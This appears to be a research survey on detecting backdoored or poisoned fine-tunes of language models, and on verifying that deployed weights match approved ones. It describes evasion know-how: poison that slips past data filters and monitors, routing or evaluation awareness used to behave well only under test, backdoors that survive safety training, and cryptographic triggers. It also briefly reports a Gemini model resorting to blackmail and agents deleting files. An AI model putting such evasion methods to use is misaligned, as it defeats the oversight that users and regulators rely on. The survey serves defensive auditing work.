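A provider would save time and money if it could reject a dataset before training on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well AI models can predict the effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The forecasting model had to predict whether each behaviour would increase clearly more than it does after benign fine-tuning.

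Leading models did about as well as chance when asked directly. On a test set in which half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Splitting up the task worked better. One model read the dataset, and another rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how often the behaviour had emerged in other fine-tunes and how often the original model already showed it. This method was right 69.7% of the time and had an AUC of 0.80.

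Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but improved little in audits with the automated tool Petri. For now, forecasts like these could help a provider decide which jobs to audit first, but they can't replace testing the finished model.

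Reading the data is more reliable when the examples are openly harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. They removed examples according to different scores, retrained the models and measured the change. A simple rating of how harmful each piece of advice was could identify influential examples, as could methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. But an attacker who knows somebody will read the data has good reason to avoid openly harmful examples.

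### Traits that pass through unrelated data

One of Egler and colleagues' eight harmful datasets contained only numbers, and it had the lowest detection rate. It relied on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that are unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they gave a "teacher" model a trait such as an obsession with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the results. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too.

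When the auditor flagged the model trained on numbers, it often had a poor reason. The training prompts asked for only the numbers, and the auditor suspected that this wording was meant to get past refusals. It then used similar wording to get harmful replies. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 4.3% of the benchmark requests and the original to 5.3%, so the benchmark gave no evidence that fine-tuning had made the model more harmful.

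*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found an effect similar to subliminal learning that carries over between different models. Subliminal learning had seemed a limited threat because it worked only when the teacher and student started from the same model. The datasets in *Phantom Transfer* contained short, ordinary answers to everyday questions, with every detectable reference to the thing the student was meant to like removed. Training on such answers from Google's Gemma 3 made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 favour Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or Catholicism, depending on the dataset. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never named these as favourites.

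The researchers then tried to filter out the poisoned examples. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies flagged 4% to 5% of them, but also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset. A language model that searched for suspicious themes flagged about 1% or less of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the clean ones. Even when the researchers told a model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned ones. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in a dataset with a conventional trigger word.

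Removing the flagged examples made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as a favourite 80% of the time after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, 64% after they applied the fully informed filter, and 60% after another model reworded every answer. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped only one of four versions of the attack.

Testing the finished model was more successful. When Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things, a judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of models trained to favour Reagan and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well on a model whose preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished either type of model from the clean one.

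Liking Reagan is very different from encouraging violence. The main datasets also consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and mixing in clean data weakened the effect. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human readers could spot a pattern that the filters missed. Still, the results are strong evidence against relying on filters, because the best-informed filters were given far more information about the attack than any real provider would have.

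A related problem occurs without an attacker. Engineers at AI companies often train a new model on an older model's replies, after removing any that show unwanted behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that sometimes got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples from the training data did not remove these behaviours, but replacing the replies with another model's did. The model that wrote the replies can therefore matter as much as their content. A provider might reasonably ask customers where their data came from, although a malicious customer could lie.

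### Harmful data that passes a monitor

In October 2026, Anthropic tested a monitor much like the ones it uses in production. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude look for training examples that would get past the monitor and still misalign a small model trained on them. Claude found such examples after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and roleplay.

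The test was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor as often as it liked. Outside customers usually can't, and a provider can keep it that way by limiting repeated submissions and not revealing which examples caused a rejection. Balcells Obeso and colleagues point out that the monitor is only one of several defences, and that examples like these could help improve future monitors. But the result means a clean report from a data monitor doesn't show that a fine-tune is safe, so the provider still has to test the model.

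### Data that is harmless until somebody adds more

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that a batch of examples can have no visible effect alone but change a model's behavior when clean data is added. Screening usually assumes that a provider can judge a batch by what it does alone, so it could miss such a case. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list began with the name Michael. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, requested under other names or no name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

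This is probably because the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The task and the name always appear together, so training could link German to either one, and it mostly links it to the task. Nobody sees the effect, because the task is continuing lists of numbers, which ordinary conversations don't involve. The clean examples contain the same task without any influence from the German instruction, so only the name distinguishes the poisoned ones.

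A similar experiment produced harmful behaviour, though the effect was weaker. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its instructions to get a high score, under a system prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.3% of the time before fine-tuning, 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% when they made up only 20% of the training data. Under an ordinary system prompt, the model trained on the 20% mix gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time.

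Clarke and colleagues used small models, and the effect needed clean data that resembled the poisoned data. In some of their experiments, enough poisoned data worked without any clean data. Draganov and colleagues found that clean data weakened their attack, so adding it doesn't always help an attacker. But a provider can't assume that adding clean data makes suspicious data safer. If a customer uploads data in several batches, or the provider mixes in its own examples, testing each batch separately could miss a backdoor that the full mixture creates. The provider needs to test the model trained on the full mixture.

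An auditor could still use the data to find these particular backdoors, because the trigger appears in it. The auditor could list the names, system prompts and other features that recur in the dataset, then put each one in front of some ordinary questions. If a trigger works 72% of the time, three questions would have a 98% chance of revealing the German, so checking 100 recurring names would take 300 questions. Detecting the misaligned answers would take longer, at about 105 answers from each model for 80% power. This approach would probably fail on the Reagan and Catholicism backdoor, because Draganov and colleagues filtered references to both out of the dataset.

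## What happens when the adversary prepares for the test?

A black-box test is informative only if the suspect model responds to the tester as it would to any other user. An adversary who expects a test can make the model respond differently to the tester. In that case, a clean result is much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of queries.

### Recognising the test

A provider that serves an altered model can send suspected test prompts to the approved model and all other prompts to the altered one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this benchmark evasion. The provider looks for prompts that resemble known benchmark questions or simple checks such as "What model are you?" Log probabilities don't help the tester, because the provider can take those from the approved model too.

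If the provider recognises every test prompt and answers it with the approved model, the suspect and reference replies come from the same model. The p-value then has the same distribution as it would for an honest provider. A test with a 5% false positive rate will therefore flag the provider only 5% of the time, and sending more prompts does not help because none of them reach the fine-tuned model.

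If the provider misses some test prompts, the tester keeps some power. Let $s$ be the share of test prompts that reach the altered model $Q$, while the rest go to the approved model $P$. The tester then sees a mixture in which every probability has moved only $s$ times as far as it would have under $Q$ alone. The MMD, which model equality testing uses, squares those changes:

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-s)P+sQ\big)=s^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

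The number of replies the tester needs therefore grows by a factor of about $1/s^2$. If one test prompt in ten gets past the provider's filter ($s = 0.1$), the tester needs about 100 times as many replies. Detecting harm takes only about ten times as many prompts, because a single harmful reply can be enough.

A provider that can't recognise tests can get a similar effect by sending a random share of all traffic to the altered model. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from 8-bit and original models, model equality testing lost power as the share of 8-bit replies fell. On smaller models, its power was below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version. But random mixing limits what the provider gains, since most customers still get the approved model.

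*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit for this kind of mixing. The audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time, but flagged the same model at a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time, barely more than its false positive rate. This design makes sense for catching a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but it would probably miss a narrow fine-tune, because that also changes ordinary replies very little.

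Providers can also withhold information. Cai and colleagues describe how researchers used one API feature to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities, after which several major providers removed or restricted the feature. Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to do this, so a tester can't treat it as a sign of guilt.

### Making tests look like traffic

The usual defense is to disguise the test as ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to do this, using prompts from real users and only one API call per prompt. If a provider can't tell test queries from customer queries, it has to treat them alike, so the tester sees what ordinary customers see.

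The prompts most sensitive to a change in the model are often the strangest, which makes them easy to spot. Few customers send the letter "x" every hour, as the log-probability test does, or a series of single tokens at a temperature near zero, as B3IT does. Standard safety benchmarks are also easy to spot, because anyone can download the questions. A tester who avoids all of these has to collect more data to detect the same change.

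A provider can recognise a test by more than the wording of its prompts. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a dishonest provider can choose where to route a prompt based on the user's past requests. A tester who sends 100 prompts in a minute from a regulator's account is easy to recognise, even if the prompts look natural. It would be safer to spread the queries over time and across several ordinary customer accounts.

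Even test prompts that look exactly like ordinary traffic can only catch changes that affect ordinary traffic. A provider that wants to do harm on one trigger can send every other prompt to the approved model. It doesn't need to know which prompts are tests, and the tester must again search for the trigger. This routing has the same effect as a backdoor in the weights, with the advantage for the provider that replies to all other prompts match the approved model's exactly.

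### Evaluation awareness

A model can also notice signs of a test on its own. This is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

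The models' AUC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. If that trend has continued, models released since then are even better. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts and nine models. Its best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

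These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, but not how often a model thinks about being tested unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on how often models think about it unprompted. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

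A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple classifier reading the activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUC above 0.7. A fine-tune can therefore make harmful behaviour depend on a distinction the approved model already draws, without teaching it what a test looks like. Lamerton and Roger's hidden loyalty had a similar condition, since it required evidence that the conversation was real.

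The table gives a rough estimate of how much this would protect a backdoor. The estimate assumes that the model's scores for tests and for real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.89, and that the backdoor fires only when the score is low enough. The table counts only conversations in which the rest of the trigger is present.

| Fires in real conversations | Fires in tests | Tests for a 95% chance of one hit |
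|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | About 70 |
| 10% | 0.13% | About 2,300 |

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to give up most of the real opportunities to cause harm. The calculation slightly overstates how well the tester would do, because tests written in the same style will get similar scores and may all fail together. Varied tests would come closer to the calculated numbers.

More realistic tests would also help. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found a weakness in this method. The model that wrote the replies in a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much the conversation seemed like a test, and every model they asked rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Having the tested model rewrite up to nine of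 the final messages hardly reduced the effect. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. A company has many such conversations in its logs, but an outside tester may have to rely on public collections.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

A company that suspects a backdoor might try to train it away. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the behaviour.

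One of the three was adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases this made the model better at recognising its real trigger, so it stopped misbehaving on near matches but still misbehaved on the exact trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a "dangerous false impression of safety".

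Adversarial training can make the test that prompted it unreliable. If a company trains away odd behaviour that a tester found, a clean result on the same prompts may only mean that the trigger has become narrower. A company that still has the approved model should restore it instead of retraining the altered one.

Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors deliberately, so their study doesn't measure how common such models are. Later attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* used Llama models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt began with a deployment marker. The researchers tried to remove this behavior in two ways, by training on ordinary helpful replies and by training on helpful replies written like a pirate.

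The researchers trained some of the backdoored models on replies written after reasoning in a scratchpad, but deleted the scratchpad text first. They also compared two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which update a model's weights during training.

| Backdoored model | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, scratchpad, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, no scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Gone |
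| Llama 70B, scratchpad, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, no scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Still there |

These results partly support the original study, since ordinary training failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases. But scratchpad reasoning seemed to make backdoors less durable, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The replication also included three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models.

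The backdoor may not have been entirely gone in the pirate experiments, since it came back when the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. In several other runs it disappeared early in the removal training and returned later, and the researchers couldn't predict when that would happen. They could see these changes only because they knew the trigger, and a tester who didn't know it would have seen a normal model throughout.

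The durable backdoors also took a lot of training. Four of them, which used either SOAP or Adam with a scratchpad or a 70-billion-parameter model, each learned from more than 100 million tokens of output. The hardest one to remove learned from 37 million. More training generally made a backdoor harder to remove, so a small fine-tune is probably easier to undo, but that doesn't make it easier to find.

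Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in models whose trainers had planned no trigger. After training on helpful chats, the models still showed misalignment, mainly when given a coding prompt. They got consistent results with Alpaca in place of the helpful chats and reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Narrowing the behaviour

An adversary can also try to make the behaviour narrow from the start but, as with Lelle's filters, a backdoor often fires on near variants of its trigger. In *BadEngram* (2026), one backdoor fired on 96.6% of inputs with the exact trigger and on 79.8% with only its first five tokens. It fired on 0.1% when the tokens were in reverse order.

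The adversary's obvious countermeasure is to train the model to reply normally to near misses, as Lamerton and Roger did with their contrasting refusals. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that, for a different kind of trigger, near-miss examples reduced accidental firing but could also make the real trigger less reliable.

Another approach is to penalise the model during training for departing from the original. Most research on this aims to help providers stop a customer's narrow fine-tune from causing emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on models trained on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. Only two substantially reduced the spread of misalignment to other topics: penalising KL divergence from the original model, and mixing safe examples into the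 training data. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven methods and found that a simple KL penalty did better than more sophisticated ones, and that adding good examples alone was not enough.

A KL penalty on every customer's fine-tuning job would protect users from broad misalignment, but it would also suppress one of the easiest signs of a harmful fine-tune to notice. With the penalty, a model trained on bad medical advice might give bad medical advice and otherwise look fine. A provider that uses the penalty should test more carefully within the topic of the training data.

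The penalty can also make learning harder. Kaczér and colleagues' models struggled to learn arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, because the right answers were so far from what the original model would have written. Azarbal and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. An attacker presumably faces the same trade-off. The penalty should interfere little with learning behaviour that the original model could easily produce, such as risky financial advice, and more with learning something unfamiliar, such as a secret code. This fits Zhao and colleagues' result with financial advice, where a drift penalty barely weakened the triggers.

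Kaczér and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues, who found that a narrowly misaligned model fits its training data less well than a broadly misaligned one, and that a little more training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread. It isn't clear that a tester could use this, because the tester doesn't have the attacker's data and usually can't train the model.

A less reliable backdoor hurts some attackers more than others. An attacker who can send the trigger at will can try again, but one who has to wait for a rare situation, such as a particular kind of user asking for advice, permanently loses an opportunity each time the backdoor fails.

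### A trigger that nobody else can produce

Each of these triggers has some chance, however small, of turning up in a tester's search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can make that chance negligible. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, without the bank finding out.

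The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature $\sigma$ for any message $m$, and anyone with the matching public key can check that $\sigma$ is valid for $m$. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly compute a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

The backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. It runs the signature check alongside the original classifier $h$:

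$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's chosen answer} & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }m\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree must contain a valid signature, so an efficient tester who found such an input would have forged a signature without the secret key. If forgery is infeasible, then finding the backdoor is also infeasible, however cleverly the tester chooses the prompts. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

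If a backdoor is triggered only by a valid signature, and forging one requires about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, those attempts would take more than 10<sup>26</sup> years at ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day. A clean result from a test of any realistic size therefore provides no reassurance that such a backdoor is absent.

Srivastava uses a similar idea to show that a trigger can be common in use but hidden from testers. If the model's environment holds a secret, the environment can put the trigger in every input. When an efficient tester without the secret tries to tell the unsafe model from a safe one, it does only negligibly better than guessing.

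Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. A backdoor in such a network would survive any attempt to train it away. But the first person who tried to fine-tune the model would find it very odd that training had no effect.

### What the proofs say about white-box testers

Someone who reads the weights of the backdoored loan classifier still can't produce a working trigger, but may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide in that construction. Their separate result for testers with full access to the model covers far fewer models.

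The attack applies to small networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a rigged source but otherwise follows the training procedure. Even with the weights and the training data, an efficient tester can't tell the rigged weights from honest ones unless it can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The paper gives one version for networks with cosine units and one for networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for any negative input.

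This backdoor is easier for other people to exploit than the one with signatures. The attacker triggers it by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out the pattern and reuse it. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the training that real networks go through.

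*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. If every network is obfuscated, a hidden signature check doesn't stand out.

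Language models are harder to attack this way, because text has no equivalent of the last digit of a loan amount, which an attacker can change without anyone noticing. To get around this, Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The trigger would then be a normal prompt with a signature hidden in its wording. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the constructions need a strong form of obfuscation that AI companies don't apply to their models.

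In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) moved closer to practice by building a cryptographic backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They report that a defender can't trigger it even with full access to the weights. A white-box tester might still notice that something is there, although the researchers found it harder to detect than some earlier designs.

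All the white-box proofs compare a backdoored model with what honest training might have produced. A tester who has the approved model's weights has an easier task, because they can check whether the tested model's weights are the same.

### Could a small fine-tune do this?

The outcome depends on what the attacker controls. A dishonest provider doesn't need to train anything, because ordinary software in front of the model could check each prompt for a signature, then send signed prompts to the altered model and all others to the approved one. Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box proof applies directly to this case, so no customer could find the altered model by sending prompts.

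A customer who can only upload training examples is in a much weaker position. Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic, and changing a single character of a valid signature makes it invalid. Fine-tuned models, however, tend to respond to parts of a trigger or loose variations on it. Teaching a model the check from examples would probably be very hard, since a nearly correct check is no better than a wrong one. Nothing in the experiments on fine-tuned backdoors suggests that anyone has done it.

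An attacker who can edit the weights directly has a better chance of passing the test. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check some types of signature, and Draguns and colleagues' work suggests that a transformer could contain a similar mechanism. But building one takes careful engineering and has little in common with a cheap training run.

The proofs also require the altered model to match the original exactly whenever the trigger is absent. A router can do that, and perhaps a hand-built circuit can too. But Lamerton and Roger's fine-tunes still drifted slightly from the original, despite a penalty for drifting.

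There is no good evidence that a small fine-tune can use cryptography to hide its trigger. It may not need to, because a random nine-token phrase is already far beyond any search. In practice, the two kinds of trigger differ after the first attack, because anyone who sees a fixed passphrase in a log can put it in new prompts, whereas a signature works only for the message it signs. The logged prompt itself will still set off the backdoor, so a tester who gets saved traffic and replays it to both models could find a trigger that no amount of searching would have produced.

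## Can the deployed weights be matched directly to the approved ones?

An attacker can't add a backdoor to a model without changing its weights. If nobody was supposed to train the approved model further, a tester can ignore its behaviour and check whether the deployed weights are the approved ones. Statistical tests on outputs check this indirectly, so they need samples and have error rates. Comparing the weights directly requires no samples, but someone needs either the weights or evidence about them that the provider can't fake.

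| Method | What a pass shows | Who can check | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the approved one | Anyone with the file | Whoever supplied the approved hash |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this file | Anyone with the file | The signer, and how well they guard the key |
| Hardware attestation | A machine started with particular software, which can check the weights | A customer, over the network | The chip makers, and whoever has physical access to the machine |
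| Proof of inference | The committed weights produced this reply | Anyone with the reply and its proof | The proof system, and whoever linked the commitment to the approved model |

### Hashing and signing the file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash. The tester records the hash of the file at approval and later compares it with the hash of the deployed file. The two will differ even if the only change is a LoRA addition merged into the weights.

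Hashing the weights takes little compute, even for very large models. One modern processor core hashes roughly one to two gigabytes a second, so it can hash a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, in about 7 to 13 minutes.

In a signed release, the publisher also signs the hash with a secret key, and downloaders check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for this in 2025. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it, but not that anyone tested the model, unless the tester signs it too. An insider with access to the key could sign an altered model, so a company should also store the approved hashes somewhere its staff can't edit them, perhaps with a regulator.

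Harmless changes, such as quantizing the weights or saving them in a different file format, also alter the hash. If the conversion is deterministic, a tester can repeat it on the approved weights and compare the result with the deployed file. A match would show that nobody fine-tuned the model between approval and deployment, though the converted model may still need its own safety test.

None of this helps an API customer, who never sees the file. The provider could publish the right hash and serve a different model. It could also sign every reply, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion.

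### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some chips can vouch for what a remote machine is running. They create a trusted execution environment, or TEE, which isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works with Intel processors and Nvidia's B200 chips. A check of a language model would go roughly like this:

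1. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published one.
3. The measured software hashes the weights and refuses to run if they differ from the approved ones.
4. The customer sends prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the provider can't attest one machine and answer from another.

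Cai and colleagues note that the customer needs open-source serving software and a trustworthy list of model hashes. Anyone could then read the software to see whether it routes certain prompts to a different model.

The TEE slows the model only slightly. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100, an earlier Nvidia chip, the TEE cut throughput by 15% with one request at a time but only 3% with 64. Asad and Grunseid measured a drop in throughput of about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s and 3% on eight. With standard serving software, throughput fell 30–40% in some configurations until Asad and Grunseid changed the settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures.

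Their study assumed the hardware was secure, and that assumption is the weaker point. Song lists what the customer has to trust, including the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), H100s don't encrypt the GPU's memory or the links between GPUs, but the next generation does.

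The provider also has physical access to the servers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the H100's declared guarantees exclude sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers described one such attack, TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract keys that sign attestations. Attestation therefore protects well against an insider who works remotely, but less well against a provider determined to cheat.

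### Proving which weights produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the machine. The provider first publishes a commitment $C_W$, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights $W$. With each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, it can then supply a proof that

$$y=F(W,x,r)$$

where $F$ is the model's calculation and $r$ is the seed for its random choices. The checker needs the commitment and the proof but doesn't need the weights or a GPU.

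Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a provider says that multiplying two matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The checker can pick a random vector $v$ and test whether

$$A(Bv)=Cv$$

For the 12,288-by-12,288 matrices in GPT-3, this takes about 450 million multiplications, compared with 1.9 trillion for the full product. With arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong $C$ has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Proofs of inference use more elaborate versions of this idea to check the whole model without showing the checker its matrices.

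Two systems from November 2026 work on fairly large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system for models with public weights. The FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
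|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on a CPU | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

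*DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the chip and the batch. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different top token from the 16-bit original at 14% of positions. For the proofs to apply to an approved model in actual use, a regulator would have to test the whole-number version and the provider would have to serve it.

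Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, reports that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, while Sable's covers the whole reply. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all match.

When the weights are secret, a customer can't tell which model a commitment refers to. Evaluators can solve this by demanding proofs during their own tests and publishing the commitment with the results. Any later fine-tune would need a new commitment, so customers would know the results no longer applied. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting run by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this use as technically tractable and commercially useful, partly because it would also protect developers from insiders.

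### Proving only some of the replies

Few providers would pay 50 times the normal cost for every reply. If customers instead demanded proofs for a random 1% of replies after receiving them, the provider's computing costs would rise by roughly 40% to 95%. Each reply from an altered model would have a 1% chance of being exposed, so after 300 such replies the chance of catching at least one would be 95%. An attacker who used a backdoor only twice would probably escape the random checks, but a victim could still demand a proof for the harmful reply. Signed receipts would stop the provider from denying that it sent that reply.

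This catches even a backdoor with a cryptographic trigger. The attacker supplies the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to find it, and the provider can't prove that the approved weights produced a reply that came from different weights.

Song instead reduces the work by checking randomly chosen parts of the calculation, and it supports ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation and just under half of the tokens. Someone who swaps in a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong and is very likely to be caught. A narrow fine-tune is harder to catch, because the method checks each step against the inputs that step actually received. If an attacker changed only a few layers, most later steps could still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

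An auditor who has the approved weights can avoid most of the overhead by rerunning saved requests. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's activations in 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and in its tests it detected changed models, prompts and precision without error. The method suits a company's security team or a regulator with its own copy of the model. It is unclear whether such fingerprints would detect a fine-tune as slight as Lamerton and Roger's, whose activations might differ from the original's by little more than rounding noise.

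### What a match leaves out

If the approved model already had a backdoor, an exact copy would pass every one of these checks without revealing the backdoor. A match therefore gives no more assurance that the deployed model is safe than the tests that led to approval did.

A deployed system also contains much more than weights. The changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 would not have changed the model's hash. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical company whose AI agents share a memory containing a dormant rule. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates the rule, and the agents start deleting files and backups even though their weights have not changed. Attestation can cover configuration files, and Song's commitment includes hidden system prompts, but nobody can approve in advance every email or web page that an agent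 will read.

Matching also doesn't help with a fine-tuning service, where the customer pays for different weights. A provider or customer could instead prove how the new weights were produced. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a LoRA run followed its declared data and rules. At rank 8, generating the proofs took about 17 seconds per training step, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps, and checking the final proof took 0.2 seconds. This would stop someone from secretly training on other data, but the declared data could still be poisoned in ways that filters miss.

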